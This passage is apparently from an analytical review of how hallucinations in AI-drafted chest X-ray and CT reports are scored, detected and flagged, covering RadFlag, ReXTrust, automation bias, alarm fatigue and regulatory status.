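The ventilated patient's draft shows a problem with partial credit. Suppose the misplaced tube and the pneumothorax each have a weight of 1, and the effusion, the enlarged heart and the nodule 0.5 each, for a total of 3.5. The draft gets 0.67 for mentioning the tube, 0.17 for the effusion (with two errors of detail) and 0.25 for the heart, and loses 0.5 for the invented consolidation. Its score is 0.59 / 3.5 = 0.17, which is better than a normal report. Baharoon and colleagues argue that even a partly wrong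 mention directs the radiologist's attention to the abnormality. That makes sense for an effusion reported on the wrong side, but saying the tube is correctly placed when it is in the right main bronchus could direct attention away from it. CRIMSON also ignores normal findings, so a false "no pneumothorax" lowers the score no more than leaving the pneumothorax out.

When GPT-5.2 and a radiologist found the same error, they chose the same severity category in 82%, 81% and 75% of cases for the three radiologists. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Weighting errors by severity modestly improved CRIMSON's agreement with radiologists' counts of significant errors, raising Kendall's tau from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80 across four sets of 50 reports. A plain count of the errors that GREEN lists reached 0.71–0.80.

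Errors of the same type can also differ in how serious they are. In *ReEvalMed* (2025), clinicians helped define pairs of significant and insignificant errors. Writing "severely enlarged heart" when the heart is mildly enlarged is significant, while writing "moderate-to-severe" instead of "severe" is not. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) uses this benchmark to test metrics on 200 significant errors and 200 harmless variations. It includes the harmless variations because a metric that penalises every difference would otherwise pass. RadFlag and ReXTrust have not been tested this way. The labels used to evaluate them treat any difference in severity as a hallucination, so a detector scores the same for flagging "moderate-to-severe" as for flagging "severely enlarged".

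### ReXTrust on significant findings

For the findings that GPT-4o placed in the top two tiers, Hardy and colleagues report that ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.896 (95% interval 0.882–0.909), slightly higher than its 0.875 on all findings. ReXTrust therefore seems to work at least as well on the findings that matter most, though the grading method complicates the comparison.

GPT-4o graded each negative finding by the severity of its opposite, so "no pneumothorax" counts as an emergency finding because a pneumothorax would be one. This makes sense because a false "no pneumothorax" can be very dangerous. But it also puts every true "no pneumothorax" in the significant group, and a detector can easily recognise those sentences as unlikely to be hallucinated. Restricting the test to the top two tiers keeps them but removes sentences such as "single portable view of the chest". If negative findings then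 make up a larger share of the correct statements, the AUROC can rise even if the detector is no better.

The table compares two groups of findings, using a hypothetical detector that gives almost every positive finding a higher risk than every negative one. In both groups, 90% of hallucinated findings are assumed to be positive. The share of correct findings that are negative is 70% in one group and 80% in the other.

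| Hallucinated finding | Correct finding | Pairs ranked correctly | Share of pairs, 70% negative | Share of pairs, 80% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | 100% | 63% | 72% |
| Positive | Positive | 70% | 27% | 18% |
| Negative | Negative | 60% | 7% | 8% |
| Negative | Positive | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| **AUROC** | | | **0.86** | **0.89** |

The AUROC rises by 0.03, more than the difference between ReXTrust's two results. The same detector's AUROC on false negations alone is 0.42 in the first group and 0.48 in the second, both worse than chance. Hardy and colleagues don't report how many findings were negative, so these figures only illustrate how the grading could hide poor detection of false negations. Separate AUROCs for positive and negative findings would show whether ReXTrust can detect a false "no pneumothorax".

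The grading rule can underrate errors about devices. "Endotracheal tube tip 4 cm above the carina" is a positive finding, so GPT-4o should grade it as written. Because a well-placed tube needs no treatment, GPT-4o could put the sentence in the insignificant tier. But if the sentence is wrong, as it is for the ventilated patient, the left lung may collapse.

An expert clinician checked 60 of GPT-4o's grades, 15 from each tier. The clinician moved eight of the 30 findings in the bottom two tiers up to the top two and moved none of the other 30 down, so GPT-4o seems to underestimate severity. At that rate, if the bottom tiers contained 500 findings, about 130 significant ones would be missing from the 0.896 result. Hardy and colleagues expect ReXTrust to do about as well on these missing findings because its performance was consistent across categories of finding, but their results for individual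 keywords make that doubtful.

### Pneumothorax and tubes

For these results, Hardy and colleagues took the significant findings that contained a given word and kept only those with a risk score in the top or bottom quarter, where ReXTrust was most confident.

| Word in the finding | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.91 | 0.82–0.98 |
| edema | 0.89 | 0.80–0.96 |
| pleural effusion | 0.84 | 0.78–0.90 |
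| consolidation | 0.70 | 0.59–0.80 |
| right | 0.70 | 0.60–0.78 |
| left | 0.66 | 0.57–0.76 |
| pneumothorax | 0.62 | 0.55–0.69 |
| atelectasis | 0.60 | 0.45–0.75 |
| tube | 0.58 | 0.40–0.73 |

ReXTrust did best on pneumonia and poorly on pneumothorax and tubes, which account for the two most urgent errors in the ventilated patient's draft. The F1 is micro-averaged, meaning it pools the decisions for both classes (hallucinated and correct), so it equals accuracy. The unrounded values fit this reading, since 0.6193 is 109 of 176 findings and 0.575 is 23 of 40. ReXTrust was therefore probably wrong about 38% of the pneumothorax findings on which it was most confident.

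Hardy and colleagues don't state the cut-off between a predicted hallucination and a predicted correct finding, which makes the low score for pneumothorax hard to interpret. Suppose they counted the top quarter of scores as hallucinations and the bottom quarter as correct. The 176 findings would then be half of a total of 352, with 88 in each quarter. If only 21 of the 352 were hallucinated, a perfect detector would put all 21 in the top quarter and still be wrong about the other 67 findings there. It would get 88 + 21 = 109 of the 176 right, which matches the published result. The low score might therefore reflect how rarely the drafts are wrong about pneumothorax. If they used a fixed cut-off of 0.5 instead, the score would indicate a poor detector.

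This explanation doesn't work for tubes. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the same drafting model, 77% of sentences about devices counted as hallucinated. With errors that common, a perfect detector would be right about roughly 96% of the findings in the top and bottom quarters. ReXTrust was right about 58%, which suggests a real weakness, though that figure comes from only about 40 findings.

Wang and colleagues' score for whole reports also does badly on pneumothorax. They grouped RaDialog's drafts by the findings present and calculated the score's correlation with GREEN in each group. A more negative correlation is better.

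| Patients with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No finding | −0.68 |
| Fracture | −0.46 |
| Consolidation | −0.44 |
| Support devices | −0.42 |
| Pneumonia | −0.38 |
| Edema | −0.34 |
| Pleural effusion | −0.28 |
| Pneumothorax | −0.08 |
| All patients | −0.53 |

For patients with a pneumothorax, the score has almost no correlation with the quality of the draft. The correlation is weaker in all 13 groups with an abnormality or a device than in the full set, and stronger only in the normal group. Much of the overall correlation may therefore come from normal reports and from the difference between normal and abnormal ones. Withholding the most uncertain drafts would help less among the sick patients for whom mistakes matter most.

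The correlation of −0.08 is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the size of the group. If the group had 50 patients, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.20. The correlation is also with the quality of the whole draft, which could be low because of an unrelated error. It doesn't measure how often the sentence about the pneumothorax was wrong or how uncertain that sentence was.

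### RadFlag by type of finding

Zhang and colleagues sorted sentences into six categories by keyword and published the number of flags in each. Their tables swap the headings of the last two columns. For MedVersa, the column labelled as unflagged factual sentences adds up to 375 and the one labelled as unflagged hallucinated sentences adds up to 852, but their overall results give these totals the other way round. The table for RaDialog has the same mistake. With the headings corrected, the results are:

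| Category | MedVersa: hallucinations flagged | MedVersa: flags that were right | MedVersa: all sentences hallucinated | RaDialog: hallucinations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleura | 9 of 72 (12.5%) | 56% | 18% | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| Lungs | 24 of 123 (20%) | 62% | 38% | 41 of 201 (20%) |
| Heart and mediastinum | 34 of 134 (25%) | 71% | 37% | 31 of 134 (23%) |
| Devices | 54 of 141 (38%) | 86% | 77% | 26 of 105 (25%) |
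| Bones | 7 of 11 (64%) | 100% | 18% | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Other | 19 of 41 (46%) | 68% | 46% | 31 of 104 (30%) |

With both drafting models, RadFlag catches the smallest share of errors in the pleura category, which includes pneumothorax and pleural effusion. One likely reason is that RadFlag counts a sampled report that doesn't mention an abnormality as support for a normal finding, which also makes it less likely to flag a false statement that an abnormality is absent.

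Judging by the third and fourth columns, RadFlag did not perform strongly on devices, although Zhang and colleagues say it did. Random flags on MedVersa's device sentences would have been right 77% of the time, so RadFlag's 86% is only a small improvement. It also flagged nine of the 42 correct device sentences (21%). Its flags were more informative on pleural sentences, where they were right 56% of the time and random flags would have been right 18% of the time, but there were too few of them.

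These categories are rough. A sentence with keywords from several categories goes into whichever comes first on a fixed list, so "no consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax" counts as a lung sentence. The pleural results therefore exclude some statements about pneumothorax. Errors in the same category can also differ in severity. The 141 device errors, for example, could include both a dangerously misplaced tube and a catheter of a slightly different type. The percentages for bones are especially uncertain because MedVersa made only 11 bone errors.

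### When raters disagree about harm

A study of radiology questions appears to offer direct evidence that AI errors are often serious. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice questions. Two radiologists and a senior resident rated the harm that could follow if a clinician chose each wrong answer. According to the abstract, 72% of 572 incorrect outputs had moderate or high severity.

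The 572 are all the wrong options on the question sheet, which has 104 questions with three wrong options and 65 with four (104 × 3 + 65 × 4 = 572). Each option counts once, whether every model chose it or none did. The 72% therefore describes the possible wrong answers rather than the mistakes the models made.

The raters also agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.02 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Each option's final grade was the one chosen by at least two raters, or the middle grade if all three differed. If three raters each picked low, moderate or high at random, this rule would produce a moderate or high grade 74% of the time. The reported 72% is almost the same, so it is very weak evidence about severity.

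The raters didn't know which answers the models had chosen or how often the models agreed, so model behaviour couldn't influence the grades. Farajiamiri and colleagues planned to link severity to cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, but report no such comparison. They did find strong agreement on wrong answers. At least 80% of the models agreed on one answer, while fewer than 40% chose the correct one, on one question without retrieved reference material and on three with it.

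None of this measures how serious errors in report drafts are, because the questions had no images and the models chose from options that experts had written or selected to be plausible. The main lesson for detector studies is that researchers need to show that clinicians agree on which errors are serious before reporting how many of them a detector catches. Baharoon and colleagues' detailed rules may help, and so may examples like the one Wang and Li give for the highest of their three levels, an invented pneumothorax on a normal image.

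### Counting harm instead of errors

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 errors, and two detectors each flag 40 of them with the same number of false alarms. CRIMSON's weights can serve as a rough measure of harm.

| Severity | Weight | Errors | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Actionable | 0.5 | 30 | 8 | 20 |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
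| Benign | 0 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| **Total errors** | | **100** | **40** | **40** |
| **Total harm** | | **35** | **11** | **20.5** |

Both detectors have a recall of 40%, but if radiologists correct every flagged error, A prevents 31% of the harm and B prevents 59%. These figures depend on the weights, which Baharoon and colleagues chose for scoring reports and did not derive from measurements of harm to patients. With a weight of 10 for urgent errors, A would prevent 23% and B 74%. B is better with either set of weights, but a hospital would need to choose the weights before comparing detectors.

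The same reasoning gives a threshold for each type of finding. Let p be the probability that a finding is wrong, H the average harm if it is, and c the cost of having a radiologist check a flag, measured on the same scale as H. A flag is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

p × H > c, or p > c / H

If c is 0.05, the threshold is 5% for findings with a weight of 1, 10% for 0.5 and 20% for 0.25. Findings with a weight of 0 never get a flag. Compare this with a single threshold of 30% for three findings:

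| Finding | Probability of error | Harm if wrong | Flag at 30% | Flag with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degenerative changes in the spine | 40% | 0 | yes | no |
| Moderate left pleural effusion | 25% | 0.5 | no | yes |
| No pneumothorax | 8% | 1 | no | yes |

The single threshold flags only the harmless error. The separate thresholds flag the other two findings, but at an 8% probability of error, about 11 or 12 pneumothorax flags would be wrong for each correct one. Whether that is acceptable depends on c, which should include the risk that radiologists start to ignore the flags. For negative findings, H has to be the harm of missing the abnormality, so Hardy and colleagues' rule of grading "no pneumothorax" by its opposite is useful. H for "tube 4 cm above the carina" should likewise reflect the danger of a misplaced tube.

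The formula also needs probabilities, while RadFlag only counts supporting samples. A hospital could estimate the probability of error for each count by calculating how often sentences with that count were wrong, separately for each type of finding. Zhang and colleagues suggest category-specific thresholds for RadFlag, which might help with pleural findings. In their data, wrong flags made up 1.7% of all MedVersa's pleural sentences, compared with 4.9% of its device sentences. Applying the 5% limit to pleural sentences separately would allow about 20 wrong flags instead of seven. If the flags stayed equally accurate, RadFlag would then find about 26 of the 72 pleural errors instead of nine. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because the added flags would fall on sentences that more samples support. RadFlag would still miss errors that all ten samples repeat.

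### More data or a different method

Poor results on rare findings may reflect a lack of training examples. Wang and colleagues think this is why their score fails on pneumothorax, which they say makes up about 1% of positive cases in the training data. A detector such as ReXTrust faces a similar shortage, with only about 19 examples if 1% of its 1,923 training studies showed a pneumothorax. Kale and Bajwa used probes to find some information about pneumothorax in the hidden states of models that never reported one, so a detector with more examples might learn to use that information.

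The evidence is mixed, however. Fractures are also rare in the data, yet Wang and colleagues' score had a correlation of −0.46 for patients with fractures. Tubes are common, but ReXTrust did poorly on them. Misplaced tubes are rare, as Sharma and colleagues found with MAIRA-X, so collecting more ordinary X-rays of ventilated patients might not help much. More data also affects the two kinds of detector differently. RadFlag is not itself trained, so new examples would help it only by improving the drafting model or the choice of threshold.

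Researchers could test the explanation by training the same detector on increasing numbers of pneumothorax cases and measuring how many false negations it catches. To estimate a detection rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, they would need a test set with about 96 false negations. If 1% of patients have a pneumothorax and half of their draft reports contain a false negation, finding that many would take about 19,200 unselected studies. Selecting patients with a confirmed pneumothorax would reduce the number to about 192, but the researchers would still need a separate sample of ordinary patients to measure how often the detector wrongly flags a true "no pneumothorax".

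## What radiologists do with drafts and flags

A flag prevents harm only if a radiologist notices it, checks the image and corrects the text. The studies of RadFlag and ReXTrust compare flags with labels, but don't test how radiologists respond to them. There is some evidence on whether drafts help radiologists, less on whether radiologists catch errors in drafts unaided, and only indirect evidence on whether flags help them catch more.

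### From draft to signature

Natoe AI (2026), a US company whose radiologists read images remotely, puts a structured draft in the worklist before the radiologist opens the case. The system described in Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* inserts the AI's findings into the report, where the radiologist reviews and edits them before signing. Both systems let radiologists read the draft before they look at the image. With the ventilated patient, they might read "moderate left pleural effusion" and then look for fluid on the left.

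Software could instead hide the draft until the radiologist has looked at the image and noted the main findings. The radiologist would probably have seen the effusion on the right by then, so the draft's mistake would stand out. But a hidden draft saves less time, since it can't shorten the first look at the image.

The radiologist can also write the report alone and have software compare it with the AI's findings before signing, much like the audits of signed reports. An AI error then enters the report only if the radiologist adopts it.

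Flags can appear together with the draft or after the radiologist's first round of edits. Late flags can't distract the radiologist from the other sentences during that first round, but they send the radiologist back to an image they thought they had finished reading.

The radiologist may correct an error in the draft or leave it in, and may also introduce a new error by deleting a true finding. A study that counts only errors in the signed reports can't distinguish these outcomes.

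### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A radiologist might glance at a slightly hazy lung base and sign a report of a consolidation that the AI invented. The radiologist may also stop searching too early, without looking closely at the edges of the lungs when the draft includes "no pneumothorax", or without looking for a nodule when the draft doesn't mention one.

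*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026), a review written for ultrasound staff, lists automation bias among the main risks of relying on AI. Aidoc (2026), which makes a drafting product, also acknowledges this risk for generative AI in reporting. Wrong measurements are a particular concern because a plausible number is easy to believe. For example, "Endotracheal tube tip 4 cm above the carina" reads as though someone had measured it.

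Drafts can still reduce errors overall if radiologists accept some of the mistakes. Suppose a share e of drafts contain a serious error, and a share r of reports would contain one if radiologists wrote them alone. If radiologists add no errors of their own while editing, the signed reports are at least as good as before when they fix at least

1 − r / e

of the faulty drafts. With the critical-error rates from Sharma and colleagues' comparison (4.6% against 3.0%), radiologists would need to fix 35% of the faulty drafts. For Lingshu in Lim and colleagues' study (57.1% against 30.3%, on a different scale), they would need to fix 47%. The formula treats all serious errors as equally harmful. It also ignores whose errors they are, and an invented consolidation may be a mistake that the radiologist would never have made alone.

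### Do drafts help?

The largest set of results comes from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, which develops and uses the drafting models. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* describes an internal study in which the company's models drafted reports on 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both included one of 50 significant conditions. The reviewers didn't know which source had reported each finding.

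The main result is an average "enhanced detection rate" of about 40%. This rate measures the additional findings from the models that the reviewers confirmed.

| Condition | Enhanced detection rate |
|---|---|
| Fracture, head CT | 73.4% |
| Lung nodule or mass, chest X-ray | 57.5% |
| Misplaced device, chest X-ray | 51.6% |
| Pancreatic mass, CT | 50.4% |
| Pneumothorax, chest X-ray | 46.5% |
| Free air in the abdomen, CT | 40.6% |

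The highest rate for any condition was 109.6%. A rate above 100% only makes sense if the company divides by the number of findings in the original reports, so 40% probably means 40 additional findings for every 100 the radiologists reported. On that reading, the original reports contained about 71% of the combined total (100 of 140).

These rates show how much radiologists could gain if they accepted every correct addition. The radiologists had signed their reports before the models produced any drafts, so the rates don't show what happens during review. A radiologist who accepts the additional findings may also accept some invented ones. Mosaic reports that the drafts had a rate of clinically significant errors comparable to or lower than that of the original reports, but calls this result preliminary.

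The company also measured an average efficiency gain of 27% for CT and 31% for X-rays among radiologists who used the drafts in clinical research. If efficiency means examinations read per hour, radiologists spent about 21% less time on each CT and 24% less on each X-ray. Drafts save typing, but some of the time saved could come from less checking.

These models are already in wide use. By October 22, 2026, they had drafted reports on nearly 8 million examinations under a research protocol, at an average of more than 37,000 a day. At that volume, even rare lapses add up. If 2% of the drafts contained a serious error and radiologists missed one in ten of those errors, about 74 signed reports a day would be affected. (The 100,000 daily reports in the title of Mosaic's other announcement include examinations for which the radiologist dictates the findings and the software drafts only the impression.)

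*AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises an evaluation of Aidoc's drafting product, First Read, on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. When clinicians used the drafts, clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% for CT and 31% for chest X-rays. This is closer to what a hospital needs to know, because it concerns reports that people wrote with the drafts. But the summary omits the number of clinicians, the study design, the original error rate and the funder. If the study compared reports from before and after First Read was introduced, for example, a change in staff or patients could explain part of the drop.

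A net reduction can also hide new errors. Suppose 1,000 CT reports contained 40 significant discrepancies without drafts and 22 with them, a reduction of 45%:

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies without drafts | 40 | 40 |
| Avoided thanks to the draft | 18 | 30 |
| Accepted from the draft | 0 | 12 |
| Discrepancies with drafts | 22 | 22 |

The published percentage is consistent with both scenario A, where the draft contains nothing for a detector to catch, and scenario B, where a detector that caught the 12 accepted errors could reduce the total to 10.

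### Do radiologists catch errors unaided?

The disagreement among Sharma and colleagues' reviewers gives a rough indication of how many errors radiologists miss. Over 80% of the problems were marked by only one of the three reviewers. Even if all three marked every remaining problem, the average reviewer marked at most 47% of the total ((0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 3). Some of these marks were probably matters of opinion, so the reviewers may not have missed half of the real errors. But they had been asked to look for errors, and a radiologist with a full worklist may look less carefully.

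Radiologists also miss errors that can be found without looking at the image. Yesil (2026), in *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds*, describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that gave radiologists with three to ten years of experience a set of reports containing text errors. The radiologists found and correctly categorised between 45% and 67% of the errors, and spent about a minute on each report.

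Neither study measures automation bias, because neither shows how the same radiologists would have done without a draft. To measure it, researchers could plant errors in drafts. For example, they might take X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax and give some radiologists only the image and others the image with a draft containing "no pneumothorax". If 80% of the first group reported the pneumothorax but only 60% of the second did, the false sentence would have lowered the detection rate by 20 percentage points. The study would also need correct drafts, both to make the planted errors harder to anticipate and to count how many true statements radiologists wrongly change.

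### Do flags help?

A third group in the same experiment could receive the false draft with a flag on the wrong sentence. To detect an improvement from 60% to 75%, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 readings of faulty drafts with flags and 150 without. They would need more in practice, since readings by the same radiologist or of the same image aren't independent. They would also have to include missed errors and false alarms at realistic rates, because a test in which every flag is correct would exaggerate the benefit.

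Elnaeem describes a similar comparison in breast ultrasound. Fifteen physicians read 900 lesions with and without an AI assessment, and their average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.87 with the AI. However, the AI assessed lesions and did not flag errors in a draft. Evidence on uncertainty scores is also scarce. A 2022 systematic review of medical image classification found little research on the benefits of these scores when clinicians work with AI.

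Flags could even increase the number of errors that reach the signed report. RadFlag marked 28% of MedVersa's hallucinated sentences. Suppose a radiologist catches 60% of all errors without flags and 95% of the flagged ones with them. The overall catch rate is then

0.28 × 95% + 0.72 × (catch rate for unflagged errors)

If the radiologist checks the unflagged sentences as carefully as before, the total share of errors caught rises to about 70%. If the radiologist takes the absence of a flag as reassurance and catches only 46% of the unflagged errors, the total is back at 60%, the same as without flags. If the radiologist catches fewer than 46% of them, the total is lower than it would be without flags.

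### Alarm fatigue

People who get too many false alarms start to dismiss alarms without checking them, a problem called alarm fatigue. Existing image-reading software already produces false alarms that take time to check. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to sort the true detections from the false ones.

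RadFlag placed 201 flags on 208 drafts by MedVersa, and 54 of them were wrong. At that rate, a radiologist who reads 100 chest X-rays a day would see about 97 flags, including 26 false alarms. If each flag took 15 seconds to check, that would add 24 minutes. If each X-ray normally takes two minutes, a 31% gain in X-rays read per hour would save about 47 minutes over the day, and checking the flags would use up about half of that. The added time would be shorter if the radiologist would have checked some of those sentences anyway.

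A flag that gives a reason, such as "Effusion: image classifier disagrees", may be quicker to check than a coloured sentence because the radiologist knows where to look.

### A yes-or-no flag or a score

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) tested how the presentation of uncertainty affects the decisions of an AI agent based on GPT-5.1. The agent worked with the output of an image classifier, not a draft report.

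The classifier estimates the probability of each of eight findings on a chest X-ray. To measure its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, the researchers ran it 30 times on each image, randomly switching off a small part of the network each time, and took the standard deviation of the results. The uncertainty is low if the probability of an effusion stays near 0.9 in every run, and high if it varies between 0.5 and 0.95. Adding this measure to the original prediction raised the AUROC for detecting the classifier's errors from 0.74 to 0.77.

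The agent then reviewed 500 cases under four conditions. It received either the prediction alone or the prediction with its uncertainty, shown either as raw numbers or as a flag that marked each finding as "elevated risk" or "normal". For each finding, it could accept the classifier's answer or escalate by ordering a next step such as a second reading by a radiologist, an ultrasound or a CT scan. The table gives the results for predictions with uncertainty. "Unreliable" findings are those with above-median uncertainty.

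| | Raw numbers | Yes-or-no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that the agent escalated | 63% | 79% |
| Unreliable findings that the agent escalated | 66% | 84% |
| Unreliable findings with a wrong answer that the agent accepted | 8.5% | 2.7% |

The flag clearly worked better than the numbers. A flag based on the prediction alone raised the share of errors escalated by 11 percentage points, compared with 16 points for one that included the uncertainty, so much of the benefit came from turning numbers into a decision. With flags, the agent did about as well as the error detector that produced them, which suggests that it mostly followed the flags. A rule that escalated every flagged finding might have done just as well.

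The gain required many more escalations. By definition, half of the findings count as unreliable, an average of four per X-ray. The agent would escalate 84% of these, or 3.4 per X-ray, compared with 2.6 when it saw the raw numbers. It would make about three additional escalations for each wrong answer avoided. A radiology department could not order several extra tests or second readings for every chest X-ray, and radiologists who saw that many warnings would probably start to ignore them.

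No clinicians took part, and Hauke and colleagues leave clinical validation to future work. A radiologist can look at the image and overrule a flag, so the result may not hold in clinical practice. It is still a reason to compare simple flags with scores in a trial with radiologists.

### Proofreading the text alone

A language model can also proofread a report without seeing the image. It checks for contradictions, such as an effusion on the right in the findings and on the left in the impression, or a prostate in a report on a female patient. This is useful for dictated reports, in which speech recognition can turn one word into another. But a text-only check can't show which of two contradictory statements is true, so the radiologist still has to look at the image.

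The ventilated patient's draft would pass such a check. The consolidation in the findings becomes pneumonia in the impression, and the effusion is on the left in both. A model that writes the impression after the findings will often repeat its errors from the findings. A proofreader could catch only one error, "unchanged from the previous examination", and only if the software also indicates that the drafting model received no earlier study.

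In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find contradictions in reports on cancer patients. They used 30,633 reports from Oxford and altered only the conclusions, by swapping sides, body parts or severity, or replacing the whole conclusion. The test set had 3,000 original reports and 8,500 altered ones.

| Model | Altered reports caught | Original reports wrongly flagged |
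|---|---|---|
| Small trained model, 15 million parameters | 94.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, best prompt | 84.6% | 14.2% |

Training seems to matter more than size, since Llama matched the small model's balanced accuracy of 94.4% after the researchers trained it on the same task. Some of the flags counted as wrong may be real contradictions, because the researchers assumed that every original report was consistent.

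Errors made up 74% of the test set, a far higher share than in ordinary reports. In the journal study that Yesil describes, human annotators found text errors in 4.6% of 95,582 reports. If contradictions were that common in PET/CT reports, only about 44% of the small model's flags and 22% of Llama's would be correct.

The journal study reported much better results on its own data. Qwen3, a general-purpose language model, caught 99% of the reports with errors and correctly cleared 99% of the others. Its F1 of 0.94 implies that about nine in ten flags were correct. On the set that radiologists also checked, it found and correctly categorised 96% of the errors, taking about six seconds per report. In Warr and colleagues' test, a version of Qwen3 wrongly flagged 18.6% of the original reports. The difference may come from the task. Checking a PET/CT conclusion often requires interpretation, and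 Yesil notes that Qwen3 was better at explicit factual errors than at interpretive ones.

Hartsock, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance*, tested a proofreader on real reports without planted errors. It flagged 90 of 638 CT reports (14.1%), 80 of them for a mismatch between or within sections. Two radiologists then reviewed 45 reports. They agreed that the system had correctly identified a mismatch in 27 and wrongly reported a mismatch in 5, and they disagreed about 3 more. In one false alarm of another kind, the system mistook a research coordinator's name for the patient's and flagged the patient's sex as inconsistent with the anatomy.

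Hartsock and colleagues included only four unflagged reports in the review, so the study provides almost no evidence of how many errors the proofreader misses. The two radiologists also disagreed on 15 of the 45 reports about whether the severity grade was right. They reviewed the reports long after the original radiologists had dictated them, so the study doesn't show whether the flags would have changed anything at the time.

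### What regulators have authorised

At least one drafting product, a2z-Drafter from a2z Radiology AI, has reached the European market. It detects 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis and supports report drafting. It has a CE mark as a Class IIb device, the second-highest of the EU's four risk classes. In the United States, the company has clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only for triage software, which moves suspected urgent cases up the queue.

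| Product | Images covered | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| a2z-Drafter | CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis | CE mark in the EU; not FDA-cleared as of December |
| Cognita's model, used by Mosaic | Chest X-ray | FDA Breakthrough designation in March; in use under a research protocol |
| Aidoc's First Read | Chest X-ray | FDA Breakthrough designation in June |
| Qure.ai's AI Report Drafting | Chest X-ray | Experimental; no FDA authorisation for commercial use |

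The last row comes from Geekweek's *Ponad 250 szpitali korzysta z AI. Ma pisać opisy badań za lekarzy*, a Polish news article about the product's launch at a radiology conference in Chicago. Breakthrough designation gives a company faster and closer contact with the FDA during review, but it doesn't authorise sales. First Read's designation covers only chest X-rays, although the evaluation that Yesil describes included CT. Natoe AI says the software that flags findings for its drafts is FDA-cleared, but that claim doesn't cover the drafting itself.

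All of these companies leave the final report to a physician. For a2z-Drafter, the interpreting physician must independently review the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis. The EU's AI Act classes most AI in medical devices as high-risk and will require human oversight of it. According to Elnaeem, no current framework shifts any responsibility for a report to software. But a2z's requirement doesn't specify whether the physician should look at the images before reading the draft, and a physician's signature on a report doesn't show how carefully they checked the draft.
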